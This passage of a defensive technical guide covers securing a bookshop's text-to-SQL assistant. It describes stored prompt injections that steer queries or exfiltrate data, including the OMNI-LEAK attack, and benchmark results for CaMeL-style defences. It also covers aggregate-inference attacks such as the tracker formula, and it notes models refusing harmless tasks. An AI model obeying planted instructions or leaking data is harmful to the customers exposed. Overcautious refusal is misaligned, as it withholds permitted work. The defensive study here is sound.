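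### Why the database rules do not help

If the model only writes an answer, the planted review can make that answer false, as Pedro and colleagues did with a planted job posting. If the model can also run more queries, the review can steer those queries too, for example to fetch customer 5's orders.

Row-level security allows that second query because the policy checks only whose orders they are, not what she asked. The Supabase assistant leaked tokens through an account that bypassed the row policies, but a stored injection can also succeed when the policies are correct and enforced.

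*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested such an attack on a company assistant with working access control. One agent queried a staff database, another sent emails, and an orchestrator passed work between them. Only privileged users' sessions could read the table of social security numbers, so the attacker could not get it by asking. The researchers planted text in a department name, which every user's queries could read, and then asked ordinary questions as a privileged user. They ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, and at least one of their attacks got the numbers emailed to the attacker on every model except Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but the access rules would still let a privileged user's session query the numbers.

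### Showing the rows without a model

The simplest defence is to keep the rows away from the model, as the action-selector pattern does for query templates. This also works when the model writes the query itself, if ordinary software displays the result as a table, a chart or a list of reviews. Customer 5 then sees the planted review among the others, as a stranger's opinion. If the shop also stores a star rating with each review, the application can draw a chart from this query:

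```sql
SELECT rating, COUNT(*) AS reviews
FROM reviews
WHERE book_id = 731
GROUP BY rating;
```

The planted review can only make one bar of the chart one unit taller. For questions about customer 5's own orders, a table is often a better answer than prose. But she has to read 40 reviews herself if she wants more than the ratings.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) treats stored injection as a data-flow problem and proposes that unsanitised data should not flow into the prompt. The bookshop could apply this rule by column, allowing ratings, dates and order numbers into the prompt, because a number cannot carry instructions, and keeping out review texts and customer names.

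### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A shop that wants a written summary of its reviews has to let a model read them. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, and the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

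For book 731, the plan is to fetch the reviews, summarise them and display the summary. A planted review can still make the summary false, but it cannot add a query on customer 5's orders. The plan has to contain the full text of each query. If it only reserved a step for "another query" and the model wrote that query after reading the reviews, the planted text could influence the query.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a stricter version to an SQL agent. No model reads any data from the database, so text planted there never reaches one. Code that the model wrote beforehand analyzes the data and draws the charts. The agent can still run a single query and chart the result, but it can't judge whether the data answers the question.

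This loss matters whenever the first query doesn't find the right data. Suppose the shop lists the hardback and the paperback as separate books, and all 40 reviews belong to the paperback. An agent that reads the results would see that the hardback has none and try the paperback. With a fixed query, customer 5 is told only that the book has no reviews. The developer can restore some of this ability by having ordinary software report a few harmless facts to the model, such as the number of rows. The model can then try another edition without seeing any reviews.

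### Reading each review separately

The map-reduce pattern limits how far one hostile review can reach. In the map step, the application sends each review to a separate model call that has no tools and may return only a fixed form:

```json
{"opinion": "positive", "topics": ["plot", "characters"]}
```

Ordinary software checks that every value comes from the developer's list. In the reduce step, it counts the results and displays, for example, that 30 of 40 readers liked the book and 12 praised the plot.

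A planted review can affect only its own form. If it changes the opinion recorded there from negative to positive, the count of positive reviews rises from 30 to 31. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who discuss a similar product recommender, point out that an attacker could get the same effect by writing a positive review. An attacker with 20 accounts can still shift the result, as on any review site.

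The reduce step can also use a model to turn the counts into prose if the map step passes on no free text. If each map call returned a one-sentence summary instead of a form, that summary could carry instructions to the final model.

The fixed list of topics has a drawback too. If 15 readers complain about the translation and "translation" is not on the list, the answer leaves it out. A model can suggest topics, but it should base them on the book's category or the customer's question, before it reads any reviews. The pattern also needs 40 model calls instead of one, which adds delay. The bookshop can avoid this by classifying each review once, when a customer posts it, and storing the labels. Later questions about common topics need only an ordinary SQL count.

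### Two models and a program

The two-model pattern allows free-text summaries. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Its output goes into a variable, which the privileged model can pass on by name without reading the contents. Ordinary software replaces the name with the variable's value when it runs each step.

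In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program. For customer 5's question, it might look like this:

```python
reviews = run_query("reviews_for_book", book=731)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these reviews.", reviews)
display_as_text(summary)
```

The program is written before any reviews are fetched, so a planted review cannot add a line to it. But one quarantined call reads all 40 reviews together, so a planted review can control the entire summary, for example by making it praise a different book or report a fake safety recall. Map-reduce gives a hostile review less influence but cannot produce as flexible a summary.

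A program can also contain conditions that depend on the quarantined model's output. For example, if the program fetches similar books whenever the quarantined model judges the reviews to be mostly bad, an attacker can trigger that step by influencing that judgment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker chooses among paths already in the program, so every path has to be harmless. If the program instead ran whatever action the quarantined model named, the attacker could control the tools again.

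### Removing the question before the answer

The patterns that fix a plan in advance assume that the person asking is not the attacker. Context minimisation deals with an attacker who types into the chat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a large discount. The model turns the customer's message into a database query. The application then deletes the message from the prompt, so the model writes its answer from only the query and its results.

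For book 731, the application could keep only this request:

```json
{"book": 731, "wanted": "reader_opinions"}
```

Nothing customer 5 typed can now influence the wording of the reply. This protects the shop against people who try to get an embarrassing reply and post a screenshot of it. It also helps if an attacker tricks a customer into pasting a hostile message. But the planted review is still in the prompt, so the shop would also need to use map-reduce.

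The request needs fixed fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms before it looks up a diagnosis. If the summary is free text, it can still contain instructions from the patient. A form without open-ended text prevents this, but the reply then ignores anything the form leaves out. If customer 5 asks whether the book would suit her ten-year-old, she gets a general answer unless the form has a field for the reader's age.

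### Links, images and hidden characters

Even a model without tools can leak data if the customer's browser acts on its reply. Many chat pages display links and images from the model's text. When a page displays an image, the browser immediately requests it from the address the model wrote, and that address can include private data. A link can also carry data, but the customer has to click it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list both routes in their analysis of a customer service chatbot. They also warn that an assistant could encode data in non-printing characters, which a person reviewing an outgoing email would not notice.

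The bookshop can close these routes in the code that displays the reply:

1. The application treats the reply as plain text, so that any HTML in it appears as characters instead of running.
2. If the shop wants formatting, it allows a short list, such as bold type and bullet points. Images and links are not on the list.
3. When the answer should link to a book, the model returns the book's number. The application looks it up and builds the link to the shop's own page.
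4. The application removes invisible characters.
5. The page sends the browser a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which it may load images and scripts. This catches an image that slips through the earlier steps, but it does not stop a customer from clicking a link.

Some chat pages display the reply while the model is still writing it, so these steps must run on each piece before it appears. The same steps apply to review texts that the application displays directly. If the shop sends replies through a messaging service, that service may request every web address in them to build previews, so the application should remove even plain-text addresses.

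A list of permitted websites is less safe than building links from record numbers, because a permitted site may forward visitors to any address or let the attacker read its visitor logs. Even with all of these steps in place, a planted review could still make the summary persuade customer 5 to call a phone number for a refund.

### CaMeL with its policies off

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a general agent built on code-then-execute. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes a program from the user's request, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call. A policy could, for example, block an email to an address that came from a review.

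Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided its tools among several agents under an orchestrator and tested five models, with 949 attacks per model and set-up. They switched off CaMeL's security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating plan from data. In the "CaMeL" column, each agent runs CaMeL separately. Multi-CaMeL, their extension, also protects the messages between agents.

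| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

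GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by about 20 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes the drop as modest for the strongest models. Claude Fable 5's rate fell less, and its scores are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the tasks it did not refuse, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

For GPT-5.5, this benchmark shows a drawback and no benefit, though the researchers caution that its zero result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models sometimes obeyed planted instructions, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At those rates, a bookshop that gets thousands of questions a day could expect an attack to work on some customers.

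Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to write its program before seeing any data. Some tasks need an extra action that becomes obvious only after the first result. The agent also has to know the form of each result in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions. This is a small problem for a database, which can list the name and type of every column before the query runs.

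The attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, the researchers planted text in an SQL database of job applicants. The orchestrator never read the planted text, but its program put a summary of the rows into the written instruction for a notification agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL sends the instruction and the data separately, and its interpreter rejects an instruction that contains anything from a tool. The bookshop would need the same separation if one agent summarised the reviews and another emailed the summary.

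### CaMeL with its policies on

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits CaMeL with "comparable task performance", but later tests support this claim less well when the policies are enforced. *Kairos* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran CaMeL with its policies enforced, and *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version. *SPA* (2026) tested a different system that also plans first, with and without checks on where data comes from.

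| Test on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in *Kairos*, two models | 0.2% and 0.4% | 38.0% and 40.4% |
| CaMeL in Garby and colleagues, banking only | none | 37.5% |
| Adapted CaMeL in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| *SPA* without data-flow checks | at most 0.4% | 53.0% |
| *SPA* with data-flow checks | 0 of 949 | 29.0% |

The tests used different models, so the rows show a general pattern but can't be used as a ranking. A low attack success rate also proves little unless the agent can still do its work. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's own tool filter, which blocks tools the task does not seem to need, stopped every attack in 576 banking runs. But the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks with the filter, compared with 86.6% without it.

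Garby and colleagues separated the effect of the plan from the effect of the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking setting, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so a fixed plan generally stops it. Stopping the other 47 depends on the policies. With CaMeL's policies off, three of 141 such attacks succeeded on one model.

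They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of private data. When a program sets a variable only if a secret condition holds, CaMeL marks the variable as secret on the path that sets it but not on the path that skips it. The variable can then reveal the secret without triggering a policy. CaMeL also reruns a failed program outside the tracked part of the system, so an attacker can learn a little from each success or failure. They have a machine-checked proof that their own language closes such gaps.

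The Randori agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It can do this because its program may explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had changed the file. Tracking where the data came from cannot distinguish an honest payment request from a false one in the same file.

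Copying only one part of CaMeL may give no protection. *INFUSE* (2026) added a CaMeL-style check on an agent's shell commands but kept the agent's usual loop, in which the model still reads untrusted text. It found no statistically significant reduction in attacks.

*SPA*'s checks rejected about 53% of runs, typically because the program passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. A program that only summarises reviews and displays the text never does this, so the bookshop's question service should lose fewer answers than these figures suggest. Rejections become a problem again if customer 5 can ask the assistant to order whichever book readers like best, because the reviews would then determine what she buys. In that case, the application should show her the title and price and wait for her to confirm.

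## What permitted answers reveal when combined

Even when no free text enters the prompt, numbers can reveal private facts. In the simplest case, from Section 1, only one customer lives in a village, so the village's average spending is hers. Requiring every figure to cover several people prevents that leak, but someone can still learn private facts by comparing two figures.

### Two totals and a subtraction

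Suppose the bookshop lets the public ask for total spending by groups of customers, but never for one customer's spending. The question service reads a view called `spending`, which has one row per customer with her town, the date she opened her account and the total she has spent. An attacker knows that his neighbour lives in Ashby and opened her account on 14 March 2025. His two questions produce these queries:

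```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM spending
WHERE town = 'Ashby';

SELECT SUM(total) FROM spending
WHERE town = 'Ashby' AND joined <> '2025-03-14';
```

Ashby has ten customers, and the first query returns their total spending, 5,200. The second query returns the total for the nine who joined on a different day from the neighbour, 4,630. The difference, 570, is what the neighbour has spent.

Both queries pass a rule that allows only totals, and they also pass PCC-SQL's AggregateOnly policy. The 570 appears in neither answer, so checking each query separately cannot detect it. Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge that AggregateOnly covers only single queries, and Summers and Wu leave policies over sequences of steps to future work.

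This risk arises only when the service uses other people's rows to compute its answers. Customer 5 learns nothing new about anyone else by adding up her own orders.

### Why a minimum group size fails

If the shop required at least ten customers behind every figure, it would refuse the second query. The attacker could then ask about the whole county, with and without the neighbour. He could also ask about all 100,000 customers and then about everyone except the neighbour, so the shop would need an upper limit on group size as well as a lower one.

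Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that the two limits together still fail. Let n be the number of records and k the minimum group size, and suppose the service answers only for groups of k to n − k records. A general tracker is any group T of between 2k and n − 2k records. If C is a group too small to ask about, such as the neighbour alone, the attacker can calculate its total from four permitted ones:

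```
total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T)
```

Everyone is either in T or outside it, so the first two totals together count everyone once and the members of C a second time. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C.

The paper illustrates this with an invented college with 12 employees and a minimum group size of two. The target is the only female professor of computer science, and the tracker is the group of all men.

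| Group | Total salaries |
|---|---|
| the men, plus the target | $119,000 |
| the women, who include the target | $90,000 |
| the men | $104,000 |
| the women | $90,000 |

The first two rows add up to $209,000 and the last two to $194,000, so she earns $15,000.

The method works only if a tracker exists, which requires k to be at most a quarter of n. If the records also fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes, a tracker always exists. In the bookshop, with 100,000 customers and a minimum of ten, any group of 20 to 99,980 customers can serve as a tracker, for example everyone who joined before 2024. To rule out general trackers, the shop would have to refuse figures about groups of fewer than 25,001 customers, which would make the service nearly useless. Denning and colleagues found that even then, a pair of trackers works until the minimum exceeds a third of the records. They concluded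 that complete secrecy is incompatible with exact statistics about arbitrary groups.

A minimum group size is still worth having because it stops leaks that need only one question. But it ignores how much each person contributes, so the shop also needs a rule like the US Census Bureau's. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) describes how the bureau treated a figure as sensitive if a few respondents made up more than a set percentage of it.

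### Reconstruction from many answers

Trackers depend on exact answers, so the shop might round its figures or add small random errors. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that small errors are not enough to protect the data if the attacker can ask many questions.

Suppose each customer's secret is whether she has bought a book on divorce, and a service gives exact counts of buyers. It reports that one of Anna and Beth is a buyer, one of Beth and Cara is, and both Anna and Cara are. Anna and Cara are therefore buyers and Beth is not, although every answer covered two people. If the answers contain small errors, an attacker can look for a list of secrets that would produce figures close to the ones he received. Once he has asked about enough overlapping groups, any list that fits must be nearly correct.

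Choromanski and Malkin set out the theorem's conditions. Each of n people has one yes-or-no secret, and the attacker can ask how many people in any subset have a yes. If the error in every answer is much smaller than √n, he can recover a large share of the secrets with a simple algorithm that asks about random subsets. For 10,000 customers, √n is 100, but this is only a rough guide to how large the errors must be, because the theorem concerns growth as n increases.

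A shop could weaken the attack by accepting only a few filters, because the attacker needs to choose subsets freely. But arbitrary SQL over a view with many columns nearly allows this. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an explanation on a differential privacy website, says the ideas behind these attacks usually carry over to other kinds of data.

### Refusing, auditing and rationing questions

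Some defences take earlier questions into account. The simplest refuses any query whose group overlaps too much with an earlier group. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases*, studied how hard it is to protect a database against a series of questions, and a short counting argument shows what an overlap limit achieves. Suppose every group has k customers and two groups may share at most r. To isolate the neighbour in one group, the attacker must cancel out the other k − 1 people, and each further question can cancel at most r of them:

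```
questions needed ≥ 1 + (k − 1) / r
```

If each question covers ten customers and any two questions may share only one, the attacker needs at least ten questions. If they may share five, he may need only three. The limit therefore lengthens the attack but doesn't prevent it, and any two of the three questions about Anna, Beth and Cara shared only one customer. Honest users also ask overlapping questions all the time, such as one about a county and then one about a town in it.

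Query auditing is more precise. The software records every answered question and checks whether a new answer, combined with the old ones, would determine anyone's value. For totals, each answer is a linear equation with one unknown per customer, and the software tests whether the equations, with the new one included, determine any single unknown. It would allow the first Ashby query and refuse the second.

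Auditing each new question takes more computation as the number of answered questions grows. With 100,000 customers and 10,000 independent answered questions, the table of equations has a billion entries, and checking one more question can take about a billion steps. An audit that blocks only the disclosure of exact values also allows answers that reveal that the neighbour spent between 560 and 580.

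A refusal can reveal something if it depends on the data. Suppose the service has said that the highest spending among Anna, Beth and Cara is 900, and an attacker then asks for the highest among Anna and Beth. If the answer is below 900, giving it would show that Cara spent exactly 900, so the auditor refuses. But the attacker can work out why it refused and learn what Cara spent. To avoid this, the auditor must refuse whenever any answer that is possible given its earlier ones would reveal a value, so it also refuses some questions whose true answers would reveal nothing.

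New orders create another leak. Denning and colleagues assumed that the data would not change during an attack, but the bookshop's data changes all day. Someone can ask the same question about Ashby's total before and after the neighbour's purchase, then subtract one answer from the other. The shop can reduce this leak by updating public figures once a month, so that each update combines many customers' purchases.

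A per-user budget, such as 20 questions about groups a day, prevents one account from collecting the thousands of answers that a reconstruction may need. It does little against subtraction, which takes two questions, or a general tracker, which takes four to find one total. Even if each account gets only one question, two accounts can share their answers. Auditing each account separately misses this sharing. Auditing all accounts together accounts for it, but an attacker could then use up the safe answers by asking many questions, and the service would have to refuse honest customers.

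### Tables fixed in advance

The shop can instead decide which figures to publish, check them together, and let the service answer questions about groups only from the published tables. An attacker then gains nothing by opening extra accounts, because everyone can see the same figures. The question service needs no permission on the `spending` view, and any query the model writes can return only published figures.

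The tables can still leak information when combined. If a table of buyers by town hides the only town with a single buyer but prints the other towns and the overall total, a reader can subtract to find the hidden figure. The shop must therefore hide at least one more town.

Very detailed tables are risky because many of their cells describe only one person. Denning and Schlörer suggest dividing the number of people by the number of cells and withholding the table if the average is too low. In data from 27 databases, they found that when the average was 17, the identification risk, which measures how many cells contain only one person, was about 1%. For 100,000 customers, a table of 200 towns by 12 months of joining has 2,400 cells and an average of about 42 people per cell. Splitting the table further by ten favourite genres lowers the average to about 4, so the shop should not publish the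 more detailed table.

Publishing only fixed tables is not always enough to protect the underlying data. The US Census Bureau protected its 2010 figures partly by secretly swapping some records. According to *Ted is writing things*, a blog about privacy, the bureau's own scientists later attacked some of the 2010 data with a simple method that needed fairly few resources, and it worked much better than they had expected. The bureau chose differential privacy for its 2020 statistics.

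### Differential privacy

Dwork, in *Ask a Better Question, Get a Better Answer*, presents an approach that starts from a mathematical definition of privacy and yields algorithms that provably satisfy it. In differential privacy, the definition compares two databases that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data. For every set S of possible results:

```
P(result in S, with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without her data)
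```

The same must hold with the two databases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so her data can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. This limit holds whatever the attacker already knows about other customers.

Ordinary software meets the definition for a total in two steps. It first caps each person's contribution, here at 1,000, so that no one can change the total by more than that. It then adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and usually gives small values but occasionally large ones.

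```
scale of the noise                   = 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000
standard deviation of one total      = √2 × 2,000  ≈ 2,828
standard deviation of the difference = √2 × 2,828  = 4,000
```

The attacker's subtraction now gives 570 plus an error that is typically in the thousands, so he learns almost nothing about his neighbour. But the noise makes Ashby's total useless too, because its standard deviation is more than half the true value of 5,200. The service would report a negative total for Ashby about one time in 27.

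The same noise hardly matters for a large group. If 10,000 customers spent 520 each, their total is 5.2 million, and a standard deviation of 2,828 is about 0.05% of that. The method therefore suits questions about regions and best-selling genres, but not about small towns.

Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the service drew fresh noise each time, an attacker could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the standard deviation to about 283. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons, so 100 answers at ε = 0.5 each have a total ε of 50, which is very weak protection. The service therefore needs a total privacy budget. A budget of 5 allows ten such answers in total for all users, because attackers can pool answers from separate accounts.

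Ten answers are far too few for a public chatbot. It is better to use the budget once on a set of noisy tables and let the service answer any number of questions from them, since calculations on figures that are already noisy reveal nothing more about anyone. Each time the shop updates the tables from the real data, it uses more of the budget. The code that produces the tables must apply the cap and the noise itself, because a model writing the SQL could leave them out.

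### A model trained to notice the pattern

*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains language models to recognise such attacks. The model receives a description of the database, a privacy rule in ordinary language, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. It reasons about the risk, labels the request safe or unsafe, and writes a query. Ordinary software can then withhold the query if the label is unsafe.

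Researchers used a language model to write 28,883 training conversations of one to three questions each, about 2,000 synthetic databases. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on these conversations, then trained them further to prefer responses in which both the safety label and the SQL were correct.

Their test set, ShieldSQL, has 540 cases covering nine types of attack as well as harmless conversations. The table gives the share each model labelled correctly. SafeNLIDB here is the trained version of Llama 3 8B.

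| Type | What the attacker does | Llama 3 8B, untrained | GPT-4o | SafeNLIDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | asks for the forbidden fact | 50.0% | 86.7% | 97.8% |
| Prompt injection | claims that the privacy rule has changed | 54.6% | 57.6% | 81.8% |
| Attention redirection | mixes harmless questions with the relevant ones | 52.8% | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Extreme-value ordering | asks for the highest or lowest value, then who has it | 63.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
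| Boundary probing | compares two ranges that differ by one record | 41.5% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| Complement query | compares everyone with everyone outside the sensitive group | 52.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Brute-force enumeration | tries one value after another | 38.1% | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| Aggregation inference | calculates a value from totals, averages or counts | 53.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Progressive targeting | finds an identifying detail, then asks about it | 32.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
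| Harmless | nothing improper | 57.3% | 90.7% | 84.3% |

Overall, SafeNLIDB was right in 84.6% of cases, compared with 79.1% for GPT-4o and 52.4% for the untrained model. SafeNLIDB missed one in five aggregation inferences, the type of attack that includes the Ashby subtraction. It also refused about one in six harmless conversations. Judging from the percentages, there were only 25 to 42 cases of each attack type, so the individual rates are rough. GPT-4o dates from 2024.

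SafeNLIDB did much worse on SecureSQL, an earlier test set by Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), than on ShieldSQL. SecureSQL's 932 cases mostly consist of a single question and cover direct access, inference, and attacks that use prior knowledge. SafeNLIDB scored 64.4% and GPT-4o 60.2%, where guessing would give about 50%. SafeNLIDB caught only 45.0% of the direct attacks, compared with GPT-4o's 88.2%, and scored higher overall largely because it refused far fewer harmless questions. SafeNLIDB probably did better on ShieldSQL partly because the same process generated both that test set and the training data.

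Even a much higher score would not guarantee protection. The model receives earlier questions and queries but not their results, so it has no way to detect that Ashby has only one customer who joined on 14 March. It also checks each conversation separately, so an attacker can spread questions across several. The test conversations are short, and most models in the study became less accurate as the number of questions grew.

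Some of the "safe" labels are doubtful too. Liu and colleagues treat a list of students' disabilities without names as harmless, because the user does not know the order of the rows. But a database often returns the rows of an unchanged table in the same order, so someone who also asks for the names may be able to match the two lists.

The paper also compares SafeNLIDB with differential privacy, for which it reports zero accuracy on harmless questions. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference result exactly, which a noisy total almost never does. The 5.2 million total above would be marked wrong even with an error of 0.05%. SafeNLIDB's queries returned the right result for 33.9% of the harmless cases in ShieldSQL.

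A trained model could still flag suspicious conversations for staff, but it should not determine whether the service releases exact figures about other customers.

### Learning the schema from answers

Answers can also reveal the schema, meaning the names of the database's tables and columns and how they are related. Miyamoto and colleagues cite work by Klisura and Rios (2025) on inferring a schema from the SQL that a text-to-SQL system outputs. An outsider who learns of a column called `fraud_score` can tell that the shop scores its customers for fraud, and an attacker can target that column by name.

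Error messages can reveal as much as the generated SQL. PostgreSQL reports "permission denied" for a table that exists but is off limits, and a different error for one that does not exist, so an attacker can guess table names and check which are real. The application should therefore hide the SQL and give the same refusal in both cases. These measures slow attacks, but the access rules must still hold when the attacker knows every name.

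### What language models change

Subtraction, tracker and reconstruction attacks all predate language models, but attackers once had to write queries or find a form that accepted the filters they wanted. With a text-to-SQL service, anyone who can describe a group in words can get a total for it.

An attacker could also use his own model to plan the questions, reword them to avoid suspicion and do the arithmetic. This is plausible because the tracker formula has only four terms, but it is a conjecture. Liu and colleagues tested models only as defenders, so their results do not show how much a model helps someone plan a chain of questions or how often anyone tries this on a public service.

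If the service is an agent that runs several queries per question, a single question could lead it to run both Ashby queries and subtract the results itself. A limit on questions would count this as one use instead of two. The limit on database time from the section on sandboxes would not help either, because computing a few small totals takes almost no time.

Colluding accounts defeat per-user budgets, whether or not a model is involved, because each account gets its own budget and the accounts can pool their answers. The number of accounts an attacker can open depends on how the shop checks new customers. If opening an account takes only an email address, the shop should assume that all its users share their answers and set its limits for the public as a whole.

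## Human review of templates, queries and results

Software can apply a fixed rule to every request, but some requests need a judgement about the person making them. If the bookshop receives a request for a file of all a wholesaler's orders, the wholesaler may be doing her accounts, or a thief may have her password. An employee can phone her to find out.

### Who should review

The reviewer has to work for the owner of the data, because an attacker who reviewed his own request would approve it.

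Secure research environments, where approved researchers analyse confidential records on systems that the data holder controls, do not always separate the people who request data from those who approve its release. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes one in which a "Project Controller" must approve every file that leaves, and the head of the research project usually appoints that person. This may be acceptable among accredited researchers, but in a public service it would let applicants choose who reviews their requests.

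The system must also be unable to skip the review. *The challenges of replication* describes an environment that required a second analyst to check all results before export, but relied on training because it had no technical way to enforce the rule. The bookshop's software should hold a request until an employee records a decision.

### Four points of review and their cost

Staff can review templates and policies before launch, unusual queries before they run, results before release, and logs afterwards, but they cannot review everything. If the bookshop receives 5,000 questions a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes about 167 hours a day. If each person can check carefully for six hours a day, the bookshop needs 28 people working every day of the week. An agent that runs three queries per question would triple that number.

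This supports an objection by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who call approval of every step in an SQL agent "not practical for operations" because the requests grow with the number of questions, agent iterations and database accesses. They are discussing approval by the user, but the requests would grow in the same way if staff approved them.

The load falls sharply if people see only selected items. The volumes below are invented, apart from the number of questions above.

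| Point of review | What staff check | Volume | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | templates, definitions of measures, access policies | 60 templates, 1 hour each | 60 hours, once |
| Before a query runs | unusual queries and risky changes to data | 2% of 5,000 questions, 5 minutes each | 8.3 hours a day |
| Before release | bulk exports, figures about small groups | 10 results, 10 minutes each, two checkers | 3.3 hours a day |
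| Afterwards | a sample of the logs | 50 entries, 3 minutes each | 2.5 hours a day |

The three daily tasks add up to about 14 hours, which two or three people could manage. Review before launch is the best use of time, because one hour spent on a template covers every later use of it. The reviewer can check, for example, that the customer number comes from the login. The shop has to repeat this review whenever a developer changes a template or policy, and the software should run only approved versions.

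### Choosing which queries to hold

If software holds 2% of queries for staff to review, the other 98% run unreviewed. An attacker will try to get queries through without review, so the rule that decides which queries to hold becomes an enforcement point. It has to be implemented in ordinary software that works on the parsed query, and it should hold any query it cannot classify. If a language model made this decision, a manipulated model could label its own query as routine.

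Review stops a harmful query only if the rule holds it and the reviewer recognises it:

```
share of harmful queries stopped = share held × share recognised
```

If the rule holds 90% of harmful queries for review and staff recognise half of those, review stops 45% of harmful queries. Approved queries should therefore still run through the `question_service` role with the customer's own identity, so that the access rules apply and a mistaken approval exposes no data the customer couldn't already see. If approved queries instead ran under an account with wider access, a single mistake could expose everyone's orders.

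An attacker can also flood the queue. If he uses 100 accounts to submit 20 unusual queries each, he creates 2,000 reviews, which take 167 hours at five minutes each. The shop should limit how many requests each account can have waiting, and refuse new requests when the queue is full.

*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) describes how research environments can keep such queues short by sorting outputs into four types. "Runners" make up most requests, and automatic rules can handle them. "Repeaters" need some human interpretation, "strangers" are rare cases that need expertise and should lead to new rules, and "aliens" fall outside the service, such as a request for individual records. The bookshop can sort its queue the same way. If staff keep approving queries for the average number of days between a customer's orders, the developer should write a template for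 that calculation.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Raw SQL gives a reviewer a poor basis for deciding whether to approve a query. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command and not its effect on the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

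For the wholesaler's export, the reviewer's screen could show this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | "Send me a file of all my orders since 2023" |
| The query in plain words | lists the number, book, date and status of each order that customer 88 has placed since 1 January 2023 |
| Tables and rows | reads `orders`, returns about 1.2 million rows, all for customer 88 |
| Policy applied | customer 88's rows only, with the number taken from the login |
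| Estimated cost | 40 seconds of database time |
| Reason for holding it | more than 10,000 rows |
| Recent account changes | new email address added yesterday |

The last row matters most because its query breaks no rule. The employee should call the phone number the shop had on record before the change.

Ordinary software should write the reviewer's plain-language description of a query from its syntax tree, because a manipulated model could describe a harmful query as harmless. The customer's question is also untrusted, since an attacker can use it to mislead the reviewer, for example by claiming that a manager has already agreed. The screen should label the question as the customer's words and display it as plain text.

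OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on private health data, reports in *Review process for release requests* that insufficient context accounts for about 25% of rejected outputs. Reviewers do not need unlimited access, though. OpenSAFELY's checkers see the results that researchers want to release but have no direct access to the raw data. Similarly, the bookshop's reviewers need to know how many rows are in the wholesaler's file but don't need to see the orders.

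### How carefully people approve requests

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, an effect known as approval fatigue. The best recent measurements come from coding assistants. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

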